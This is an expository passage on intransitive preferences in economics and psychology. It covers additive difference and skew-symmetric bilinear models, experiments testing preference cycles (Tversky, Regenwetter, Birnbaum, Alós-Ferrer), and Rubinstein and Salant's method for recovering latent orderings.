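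| 1 | 2 | 0 | b over c | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | c over a | no, because c is noticeably better |

In each row, the other two pairwise choices were arbitrary. The choice from the full menu rules out the last row but is consistent with the others. The utilities in the top row rank the options a, c, b, which contradicts two of the three pairwise choices. So if some choices were arbitrary, the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices need not be the right one. Arbitrary choice becomes a much less plausible explanation if the person makes the same choices every time, which is why experiments on cycles repeat their questions.

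A semiorder measures utility with a margin of error. The numbers 1.6, 1 and 0 would represent the preferences among x, y and z equally well. Every finite menu still has at least one option that nothing noticeably beats. There may be several such options, and they need not be equally good. From {x, y, z}, for example, the person might take y although x has a higher utility.

An observer can sometimes detect differences that a person cannot notice. If she is indifferent between x and y but noticeably prefers x, and not y, to z, then x must have higher utility than y. Davidson and his co-authors would ask her to draw a similar conclusion about her own preferences. If she considered neighbouring options equal in value, she would go from the best option to the worst through a series of even swaps. They argue that, to be rational, she must accept that at least one pair of neighbours differs in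 value, even if she cannot tell which.

### Additive differences: comparing one attribute at a time

A larger concession allows genuine cycles of strict preference. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer takes the brighter one. Otherwise, the employer takes the more experienced one. Suppose the applicants are:

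| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| a | 120 | 6 |
| b | 123 | 4 |
| c | 126 | 2 |

The employer chooses a over b and b over c based on experience, but c over a based on intelligence. These pairwise choices match those in the example data and follow from a rule many people would find sensible.

Tversky treats this rule as an extreme case of what he calls the additive difference model. In an ordinary additive model, the employer gives each applicant a total score and compares the totals. In the additive difference model, the employer compares the applicants on one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Formally, x beats y when

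φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

Here uᵢ gives an option's value on attribute i, and φᵢ converts a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and reversing the difference changes only the sign of the result.

The employer can produce the cycle without ignoring any information. The employer could count each year of experience as 1, then divide the difference in IQ by 3 and cube the result, so that large IQ gaps count disproportionately more.

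| Comparison | Experience | Intelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| b against c | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| c against a | −4 | +8 | +4 |

Every total is positive, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Without the cubing, c's advantage over a in intelligence would be only 2. Then a would beat c by 2, and the ranking would be a, b, c.

Tversky proves that this is typical. With three or more attributes, the model is transitive only if every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, in which case the model reduces to the ordinary additive one. With two attributes, it is transitive only if the two functions are identical except for a change of unit. With one attribute, it is always transitive.

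The same mechanism could operate in another of Tversky's examples, in which a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, and a radio adds $47 and power brakes $64. Each increase seems negligible, but after adding these and other extras, the buyer ends up with a car at $2,593 and realises that the extras together are not worth $504.

The model measures the value of each attribute and the importance of differences in it, but in general it gives no total score for an option. If the employer compares applicants two at a time and keeps the winner, whoever sets the order of the interviews can decide who gets the job. Starting with a and b leads to c, starting with b and c leads to a, and starting with a and c leads to b.

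### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility: a number for each pair

The totals in the last table belong to pairs of applicants. Fishburn (1982), in *Nontransitive measurable utility*, based a theory of choice between lotteries on numbers of this kind. The theory is now known as skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It uses a function φ(x, y) that is positive if the person prefers x to y, negative if she prefers y to x, and zero if she is indifferent. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). "Bilinear" means that the value for two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of the values for pairs of their possible outcomes.

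Suppose φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 1 and φ(c, a) = 4. To compare c with a coin toss between a and b, we average φ(c, a) = 4 and φ(c, b) = −1. The result is 1.5, so the person prefers c.

We can measure these numbers by finding where the person is indifferent. If she finds c exactly as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of a and an 80% chance of b, then

0.2 × φ(c, a) + 0.8 × φ(c, b) = 0

So φ(c, a) is four times φ(b, c). Choosing a unit fixes the remaining numbers. The four choices in the example data reveal only the signs of the numbers, so we would have to ask about lotteries to find their sizes.

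Expected utility is the special case where φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case, φ(a, b) + φ(b, c) + φ(c, a) is zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is 6, so no utilities could produce these values of φ.

The theory keeps the ability to predict choices between lotteries, but gives up a best option among a, b and c. A best option returns if the person can choose a lottery. Consider one that gives a with probability 1/6, b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/6. Compared with a, its value is

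2/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × 4 = 0

It is also zero compared with b and with c, and therefore with every lottery over the three. So she does not prefer any option or other lottery to this one. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a lottery exists for every finite set of options. But after the draw, she has one of the three options and prefers another, so she is no better protected against a money pump than before.

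### Preference functions for the weak axiom

Economists can assign numbers to pairs of options without asking people about lotteries. In *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020) study shoppers whose choices never reverse directly but may form longer cycles. They borrow an example with three goods, in which a shopper buys a different bundle each week as prices change.

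| | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 22 (bought) | 13 | 25 |
| Week 2 | 25 | 22 (bought) | 13 |
| Week 3 | 13 | 25 | 22 (bought) |

In week 1, the shopper bought bundle 1 when bundle 2 was cheaper, which reveals a strict preference for bundle 1. Likewise, the shopper prefers bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 3 to bundle 1. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit these purchases. But whenever the shopper chose one bundle over another, the chosen bundle was too expensive in the week they bought the other, so the purchases satisfy a version of the weak axiom.

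Aguiar and colleagues use a preference function r(x, y), which is zero or positive when the shopper ranks x at least as high as y. They prove that a finite set of purchases satisfies their version of the weak axiom exactly when it fits some continuous preference function that increases when goods are added to x and never makes r(x, y) and r(y, x) both positive. They also show that this function can always be chosen to be skew-symmetric, meaning that r(x, y) = −r(y, x).

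They read such a function as a compromise among several "selves" within the shopper, each with its own utility function. The shopper ranks x at least as high as y if every self in some coalition agrees. Direct reversals cannot occur if every two coalitions share a member, because that member would have to vote both ways. The tenant who always took the flat that won on two of three criteria fits this description, since any two majorities of the three criteria share at least one criterion.

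Prediction can be impossible when there is no best option. Suppose that in a fourth week the shopper again has 22 to spend, and each price is the average of its first three values, or 10/3. Each of the original bundles contains six units, so each now costs 20.

1. Whatever the shopper buys with the full 22, all three original bundles are cheaper. The purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for the new bundle over each of them.
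2. The new bundle's average cost at the first three weeks' prices is 22, so it cost no more than 22 in at least one of those weeks.
3. In that week, the shopper could have afforded the new bundle but bought an original one, which contradicts step 1.

So any purchase in the fourth week would violate the weak axiom. Aguiar and colleagues prove that a stronger condition prevents this. If there are L goods and the data contain no revealed-preference cycles of L bundles, though they may contain longer ones, then every new budget has at least one bundle the shopper could buy without violating the weak axiom.

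A preference function can represent the pairwise choices in the example if we set r(a, b), r(b, c) and r(c, a) to 1 and their reverses to −1, but this only rewrites the choices as numbers. The theorem about shoppers has more content because its functions must also respect the amounts of each good. The function above also cannot explain the choice from the full menu, where the person took a even though c was available and r(c, a) is positive.

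### Choosing without a best option

When no option beats all the others, a theory needs another rule for what the person may choose. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) uses the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. If a, b and c form a cycle and each beats d, the top cycle is {a, b, c}, and the theory predicts only that the person will not choose d.

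Nishimura and Ok narrow the prediction by separating the comparisons a person is sure about from those she finds hard. They first remove any option that a sure comparison rules out, then take the top cycle of what is left. To keep the two kinds of comparison consistent, they also require that if she is sure x is at least as good as y, and she ranks y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z.

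Under this requirement, she cannot be sure of any pairwise preference in the example data. If she were sure that a is better than b, then her choice of b over c would commit her to ranking a at least as high as c, but she strictly prefers c to a. The same argument applies to the other two comparisons. The theory therefore allows her to choose any of the three options from the full menu, so it is compatible with her choice of a but could not have predicted it.

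## Are people's preferences intransitive, or only their choices noisy?

Replacing a utility function with one of these weaker scales makes sense only if people's preferences really form cycles. A person who makes each of the three pairwise choices in the example data once might have cyclic preferences, or she might have made a mistake or changed her mind between questions. Osborne and Rubinstein's survey about holiday packages can't distinguish these possibilities, because respondents compared each pair only once. Psychologists have therefore had people choose from the same pairs many times, but still disagree about the results.

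### Tversky's gambles

Tversky reported the best-known of these experiments in the 1969 article in which he set out the additive difference model. The experiment used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

| Prize | Chance of winning | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

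Tversky printed each prize on a card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 25 cents was easy to read but a difference of 1/24 of the disc was hard to see. He expected some people to choose the higher prize when they compared neighbouring gambles and the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who chooses this way must violate transitivity somewhere between the top and bottom of the table.

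Tversky looked for people like this among 18 Harvard undergraduates. In a preliminary session, each student chose three times from each of the four neighbouring pairs and three times between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles. Eight students took the higher prize on most of the neighbouring pairs but preferred the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one, and he invited only those eight back. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. They could not say they were indifferent. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

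The first of the eight students chose $5.00 over $4.75 on 75% of trials, $4.75 over $4.50 on 85%, $4.50 over $4.25 on 80%, and $4.25 over $4.00 on 85%. But the student also chose $4.00 over $5.00 on 85% of trials. Six of the eight students produced majority cycles, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. All the violations went in the direction he had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced as many in the other direction. One student described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

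Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are, so it was reasonable to select promising students. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with the gambles above. Only six met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he used smaller prizes 10 cents apart.

### Transitivity for repeated choices

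People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky said that a person prefers x to y if she chooses x more than half the time. Let p(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x from the pair {x, y}. There are three common ways to extend transitivity to such probabilities. All apply when p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, and they differ in how large p(x, z) must then be.

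| Condition | p(x, z) must be at least | If p(x, y) = 0.6 and p(y, z) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z) | 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z) | 0.8 |

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning utilities into choice probabilities, satisfies all three.

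Tversky's first student violates even weak stochastic transitivity. If a person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair, her majority choices will match her ranking, so they cannot form a cycle. Tversky concluded that inconsistency alone could not explain such violations, but his conclusion assumes that the person's ranking stays the same.

### How consistent rankings produce a majority cycle

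*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his supervisor a choice between two of three meeting places, a, b and c. She picks a over b two thirds of the time, b over c two thirds of the time, and c over a two thirds of the time. The student suspects that she is irrational. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, so her ranking changes with the building.

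| Day | Ranking, nearest first | a or b? | b or c? | a or c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| Wednesday | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| Friday | c, a, b | a | c | c |

Her preferences are transitive on each day, but the majority choices in the last three columns form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with days in place of voters.

A model in which a person draws one of several rankings at each choice is called a mixture model. Mixtures of transitive rankings can't produce just any set of probabilities. To see why, take any ranking of x, y and z without ties, and consider three statements: x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. They cannot all be true, because that would be a cycle, so at most two of them are. Averaging over all the rankings in the mixture gives

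p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2

Since p(z, x) = 1 − p(x, z), we can write this as p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1, known as the triangle inequality. The supervisor's probabilities add up to 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, exactly the maximum.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a man who picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and seems more consistent than she does. But his total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can account for his choices. A mixture could do so only if he picked a over c at least 80% of the time.

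Someone who made the pairwise choices in the example data every time would have a total of 3. But making them once proves very little, because if the supervisor's ranking were redrawn for each question, she would give those three answers with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

Tversky's first student slightly exceeds the limit. For the $5.00, $4.25 and $4.00 gambles, the total is 0.45 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.15. The student chose 20 times from each pair, so the excess amounts to three choices out of 60.

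Breaking the triangle inequality doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic either. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a person who always ranks x above y and y above z. She makes a mistake 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% when choosing between x and z. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, the same as the student's. So a fixed ranking with occasional mistakes can break the triangle inequality but not weak stochastic transitivity, and a ranking that varies can do the reverse.

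### Testing the mixture model

Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that most of this literature had used the wrong condition, the wrong statistics, or both. Tversky's significance test assumed a standard chi-square distribution, which is incorrect when a hypothesis only sets limits on probabilities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the mistake in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Few psychologists noticed, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later publications that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but it did not consider mixture models.

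Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's prizes, adjusted to 2007 dollars. In another, all the gambles had the same average payout, which should have made the choices harder. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates for things such as sandwiches and film rentals.

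| Data | Outside the triangle limits | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's 8 students | 6 | 1 |
| 107 group data sets from other studies | 12 | 4 |
| 18 new students, Tversky's gambles updated | 4 | 1 |
| 18 new students, equal average payouts | 8 | 1 |
| 18 new students, gift certificates | 6 | 0 |

A test at the 5% level should produce about five false alarms in 107 data sets and about three in the 54 from the new experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences.

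The individual results are more informative than the group results. A group must satisfy the triangle inequality if everyone in it has transitive preferences, but it may also do so if some members have cyclic preferences and the others outweigh them. The new experiment avoids this problem by analyzing each student separately. Both of its significant violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If false alarms were independent, the chance that any of the 18 students would produce two that extreme across the three sets of gambles would be less than 1 in 180. So this student was probably a real exception to the mixture model, though a fixed ranking with uneven mistakes could also explain the result.

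The test could also have missed some cycles. In simulations where the true probabilities lay outside the limits, it rejected the mixture model 77% of the time. But Regenwetter and colleagues drew those probabilities at random from all the possibilities, so many would have been far outside the limits, and the test would detect a mild violation less often.

Counting cycles is not a good substitute. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one cycle of three numbers. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles. In the new experiment, the exceptional student produced 29 and 46 cyclic triples in the two sets of cash gambles. Twelve data sets contained more than 29 but did not significantly violate the model.

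Most of these experiments also forced people to choose. A person who is indifferent between two gambles may pick each about half the time, and small samples of such choices easily produce majority cycles. In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) let people say they were indifferent, and presented each pair 45 times. The choices fitted a mixture of rankings that allow ties. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober recommended that researchers stop developing new theories of intransitive choice and instead explain why preferences appear to be so well ordered.

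Practice may also reduce inconsistency. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. Participants could avoid choosing, at an expected cost. Significantly more of them behaved like utility maximisers at the end than at the beginning.

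### What the proportions leave out

A good fit to the mixture model does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. Imagine someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on two thirds of days, and the reverse on the other days. She chooses a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time, just like the supervisor, but her preferences are cyclic every day. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data too. They prefer the transitive model because it is simpler and allows far fewer patterns of choice.

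An observer can tell these two people apart only by looking at which choices occur together. The supervisor never completes a cycle within a single day, while the other person completes one every day. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum used this kind of information in a 2011 reply to Regenwetter and colleagues. Their method assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that her preferences may change between blocks of trials but not within one, and that she sometimes makes mistakes.

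Asking each question twice in a block makes it possible to estimate how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she has the ranking a, b, c and answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. She gives the answers in the example data when she makes a mistake only on the pair {a, c}, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. She gives the same cyclic answers twice in one block less than 1% of the time. If she repeats them much more often than that, mistakes are a poor explanation.

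Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, applied this method to people who answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles came from a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, who wanted to catch people choosing whichever gamble was more likely to pay more. This rule can produce a cycle. For example, suppose each of these gambles pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

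- Gamble A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Gamble B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Gamble C pays $3, $5 or $7.

If the gambles are independent, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. All three have an average payout of $5. Butler and Pogrebna observed some cycles in the direction the rule predicts, but more in the opposite direction. Birnbaum's reanalysis of their data found small but significant violations of transitivity in four of 11 sets of three gambles.

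### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate preferences from noise by also measuring how long people take to choose. Their model gives each pair of options x and y a strength of preference v(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x. Like Fishburn's numbers for pairs, these values can form a cycle. When the person chooses, random noise changes the strength, and they choose x if the result is positive and y if it is negative. The noise can have a different distribution for each pair, and the distribution can be lopsided, but it must average zero.

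The identifying assumption is that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger. Many experiments support this as a general tendency. Under this assumption, a person reveals a preference for x over y if, for every deadline, she chooses x within it at least as often as y.

1. A choice is faster than the deadline only if the momentary preference is stronger than some level k. Fast choices of x therefore have strengths above k, and fast choices of y have strengths below −k.
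2. If fast choices of x are at least as common as fast choices of y for every deadline, then strengths above k are at least as common as strengths below −k for every k.
3. The average strength is therefore zero or positive. Since the noise averages zero, v(x, y) is also zero or positive.

The supervisor's choices show how this test can expose a false cycle. Suppose that each day her nearest place has a utility of 2, the next 1 and the furthest 0. She chooses a over b on Monday and Friday, each time by a margin of 1. On Wednesday she chooses b over a by a margin of 2, so she should choose faster that day. The test therefore does not reveal a preference for a, although she chooses it twice as often. More generally, the average difference between two options' utilities equals the difference between their average utilities, and average utilities can't form a cycle, however much the person's ranking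 varies.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing data sets, both of which used gambles with a single prize.

| | Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) | Kalenscher and co-authors (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices from each pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
| Possible cycles in which response times reveal every preference | 21% | 54% |
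| Share of those in which the revealed preferences are cyclic | 19% | 14% |

The percentages are averages across participants, who varied widely. In Kalenscher's data, the share in the last row ranged from zero to 50%. The paper concludes that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles.

That conclusion holds only if the assumption about speed applies in the same way whichever option the person chooses. Someone who reads the prizes first and only sometimes considers the probabilities might quickly choose the option with the higher prize without strongly preferring it. A researcher using the test would then mistake the order in which she considers the attributes for the strength of her preference.

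Sampling error is also a concern, because the proof applies to true probabilities and the data contain only a few choices from each pair. The paper's example of a genuine cycle is participant 27 in Kalenscher's experiment, who chose $400 over $425 on 65% of trials, $425 over $450 on 90%, and $450 over $400 on 60%. The smaller prizes had better odds. The last figure is about 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would choose $450 at least that often about a quarter of the time. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, had already analysed the same experiment using only the choices. If the two papers number the participants in the same way, Brown and colleagues found that a mixture of transitive rankings was the best model for participant 27.

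This cycle also runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's. His students took the higher prize when gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart, but participant 27 did the reverse. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that this pattern is common. People accept a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, then accept much worse odds to get the large prize back. A rule that ignores small differences in prizes would explain this, so the pattern fits Tversky's general idea but not the particular rule he proposed for these gambles.

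### Testing theories that predict cycles

Some researchers look for cycles where a specific theory predicts them. According to regret theory, for example, a person choosing a gamble considers how she would feel if the one she rejected had paid more. The value of a gamble then depends on the alternative, which can lead to cycles. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured how strongly regret and the similarity of options affected each participant, then designed choices for that person in which theories based on regret or similarity predicted cycles. They found few cycles, and could not reject the hypothesis that those few were random errors. Prospect theory, which values each gamble separately and is therefore transitive, predicted the choices significantly better. This is stronger evidence against these explanations of cycles than against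 cycles in general.

Other theories have done better, including an additive difference model that fits most individuals' choices well in six replications of Tversky's experiment. Many of those individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. *Violations of transitive preference* compares this kind of explanation, in which advantages on one attribute can compensate for disadvantages on another, with rules that ignore small differences.

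The strongest recent evidence for cycles comes from *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), which uses the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. Across three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, some people still violated transitivity. Violations were much less common when the display made it easier to consider all of an option's attributes together. We would expect this if cycles arise from comparing options one attribute at a time, as in the additive difference model. The rate of cycles in an experiment therefore depends partly on how the experimenter displays the options.

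Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) used household spending data from the UK Family Expenditure Survey. The data contradicted a model in which every household maximises a utility function, however much those functions differ between households. They were consistent with a more general model that allows cyclic preferences and requires only that households prefer more to less. But the survey covers different households each year, so it cannot show which households have cyclic preferences, or whether any would repeat a cycle.

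### How much of the inconsistency is noise?

Regenwetter and colleagues attribute nearly all apparent intransitivity to variation in transitive preferences. In their own experiment, this explanation was statistically acceptable for 52 of the 54 data sets.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues put an upper limit on the share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that noise could explain. On average, response times confirmed 19% of each participant's violations in the data from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, and 40% in Kalenscher's data, so noise could explain at most 81% and 60%. They suspect that the true shares are lower, because cycles were about as common where response times revealed every preference as they were overall, but they acknowledge that this is only suggestive.

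Brown and colleagues' analysis of Kalenscher's data falls between these positions. They compared models that require transitive preferences with models that allow cycles. A transitive model was best for 14 of the 30 participants, one that allows cycles was best for seven, and the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. For one of the seven, a mixture of transitive rankings also had strong support.

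So noise could explain most of the majority cycles in these experiments, but probably not the cycles of every person who produces them. These rates should not be applied to everyday choices, because the experimenters picked gambles they expected to cause cycles. Some of what economists call noise is also not random. In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) use investment choices from four studies to show that the noise term in a standard utility model also captures systematic behaviour that the model's utility functions cannot describe.

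The kind of noise matters for inferring utilities. If a person has one ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time on each pair, an observer with enough repeated choices can recover the ranking from the majority choice for each pair. The supervisor has no such ranking, and her majority choices form a cycle. With the utilities above, each meeting place has an average utility of 1, so an observer who used those averages would conclude that she is indifferent between all three, although on any given day she has a clear favourite.

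## How do Rubinstein and Salant recover a latent ordering?

The supervisor's ranking changes because a meeting place really is better for her on the days when it is close. Rubinstein and Salant instead study people whose rankings change with irrelevant circumstances. They assume that such a person has a single latent preference, which reflects her welfare, and that the circumstances distort it systematically. An analyst who knows how the distortion works can then try to undo it.

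### The method

The method deals with orderings, which here means rankings of a finite set of options without ties. It has four steps.

1. Collect the orderings that the person displays in different circumstances.
2. Make a conjecture about why they differ, and express it as a distortion function.
3. Look for latent orderings that could have produced all the data. If there are none, reject the conjecture.
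4. Otherwise, treat every latent ordering that could have produced the data as a candidate. If several conjectures survive, keep the candidates from all of them.

Let D(≻) be the set of orderings that someone with the latent ordering ≻ might display. Then ≻ is a candidate if D(≻) contains every ordering in the data.

The standard theory of rational choice is the special case in which D(≻) contains only ≻ itself, so anyone who displays two different orderings refutes it. If D(≻) instead contains every possible ordering, no data could refute the conjecture, but every ordering would remain a candidate for ≻.

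The orderings can come from surveys in which people rank their options, or from choices. To get them from choices, Salant and Rubinstein use an extended choice function, which gives the option a person chooses from each menu in each frame. If her choices within a frame are consistent, they reveal one ordering for that frame. Suppose a shopper gives a, b and c utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but adds 1.5 to the shop's default option. Her choices reveal a > b > c when a is the default, b > a > c when b is the default, and a > c > b when c is the default.

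Some framing effects do not produce an ordering. Suppose a person considers only the first two options on a list and takes the better one. The list is x, y, z, and she likes z best and x least. From the full list she takes y because she never considers z, but from {y, z} she takes z. These choices violate the weak axiom within a single frame, so the method has no ordering to start from.

### Satisficing with perfect recall

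A man who takes the first option that meets his standards is a satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, even if those standards are higher on Mondays than on Fridays. Satisficers differ in what they do when no option is good enough. A recruiter, for example, might call back the best candidate she interviewed, which Rubinstein and Salant call satisficing with perfect recall.

If the man's latent ordering is c, a, b and he sees the options in alphabetical order, the ordering he displays depends on how high his standards are.

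| Good enough | Displayed ordering |
|---|---|
| c only, or nothing | c, a, b |
| c and a | a, c, b |
| all three | a, b, c |

Options that are good enough always come first, in the order of presentation. The rest follow in their true order.

To recover the latent ordering, the analyst reads each displayed ordering from the top and stops where it differs from the order of presentation. Every option after that point was not good enough, so it must be worse than everything displayed above it.

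- Monday's ordering is c, a, b. It departs from alphabetical order immediately after c, so neither a nor b was good enough. Therefore c is better than a and b, and a is better than b.
- Friday's ordering is a, c, b. It departs from alphabetical order after c, so b was not good enough, and both a and c are better than b.

Together, these inferences give c over a over b.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that the data fit the conjecture exactly when no two of these inferences contradict each other. If none do, the analyst can take any ordering that agrees with all the inferences and assume that, on each occasion, the options before the stopping point were the only ones good enough. That reproduces all the data, so every such ordering is a candidate. If Friday's ordering had been b, a, c, it would have implied that a is better than c. Monday's ordering implies the reverse, so the analyst would have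 had to reject the conjecture.

The latent ordering is uniquely determined exactly when at least one displayed ordering reverses the order in which the person saw its top two options. Monday's ordering does this, so under the conjecture it is enough to identify the whole latent ordering. Friday's ordering doesn't narrow the answer further, though it could have refuted the conjecture. Friday's ordering alone would have left both c, a, b and a, c, b as candidates.

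This test is not very demanding. Three options can be ordered in six ways, which gives 15 pairs of different orderings. When the options appear in alphabetical order, satisficing with perfect recall can explain seven of these pairs, so a pair picked at random would pass almost half the time.

The answer also depends on the analyst knowing the order of presentation. Suppose the man had seen the options in the order c, b, a. Friday's ordering would then depart from the order of presentation immediately after a, which would make a the best option. Monday's would depart from it only after a, which would show only that b is the worst. The same two orderings would then imply that a is better than c and c is better than b.

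### Changing standards or changing the order

The Monday and Friday data are informative because the man's standards change. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) considers a satisficer whose standards stay the same while the order of presentation changes. It examines when an analyst can learn enough to nudge someone, which means framing a choice differently so that the person chooses better.

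Suppose a person's latent ordering is c, a, b, d, and she always finds her top two options good enough. When the options appear in alphabetical order, she displays the ordering a, c, b, d. If c appears before a, she displays c, a, b, d. She always takes whichever of a and c comes first, so however many orders of presentation the analyst tries, the analyst can never find out which she prefers or which to put first for her benefit.

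A different kind of mistake makes the problem much easier. Suppose the same person uses a search engine that shows two options on the first page and two on the second. She looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available, and she always takes the best available option on the page she is looking at.

| First page | Displayed ordering | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a, b, c, d | a is better than b, and c is better than d |
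| a and d | a, d, c, b | a is better than d, and c is better than b |

Both a and c are better than both b and d, so the best first page shows a and c. The analyst knows this without knowing whether the chooser prefers a or c. Showing her that page would complete the ordering, because she would then choose directly between a and c, and between b and d on the second page.

For this model, Benkert and Netzer prove that two or three well-chosen first pages are always enough to find the best first page, however many options there are. In other models, even when the choices can eventually reveal the latent ordering, finding the best frame for m options can take up to m! − 1 observations, which is 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten.

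### Satisficing with no recall

A recruiter may be unable to go back to earlier candidates because they have taken other jobs. If nobody is good enough, she has to take the last person she interviews. Rubinstein and Salant call this satisficing with no recall.

We can then use the last option on the list to tell which others are good enough. The recruiter chooses an earlier candidate over the last one only if the earlier candidate meets her standard. So everyone she ranks above the last candidate is good enough, everyone she ranks below is not, and the first group is better than the second. But we can't tell from the data how good the last candidate is, because the recruiter may choose that person on merit or because nobody else is left.

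The man's Monday choices refute this conjecture. He took c from the full menu, so neither a nor b was good enough. With no recall, he should have taken b from {a, b} because b comes last. He took a instead. His Friday ordering of a, c, b fits the conjecture, but by itself it would show only that a is better than b, and c could be anywhere in the latent ordering.

### Small assessment errors

Some distortions affect what people say about their preferences. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a voter ranks a left-wing party L, a centre party C and a right-wing party R. She reports the order L, C, R on one occasion and C, R, L on another. The analyst conjectures that she makes small errors in judging how much she likes each party.

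Suppose a person's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and she misjudges each by less than 1. She might value her first choice at 1.4 and her second at 1.6, and so report them in the wrong order. But she will always value her first choice at more than 1 and her third at less than 1, so she never reverses those two. In general, errors this small can only swap options that are next to each other in the latent ordering, and no option can be in more than one swap at a time.

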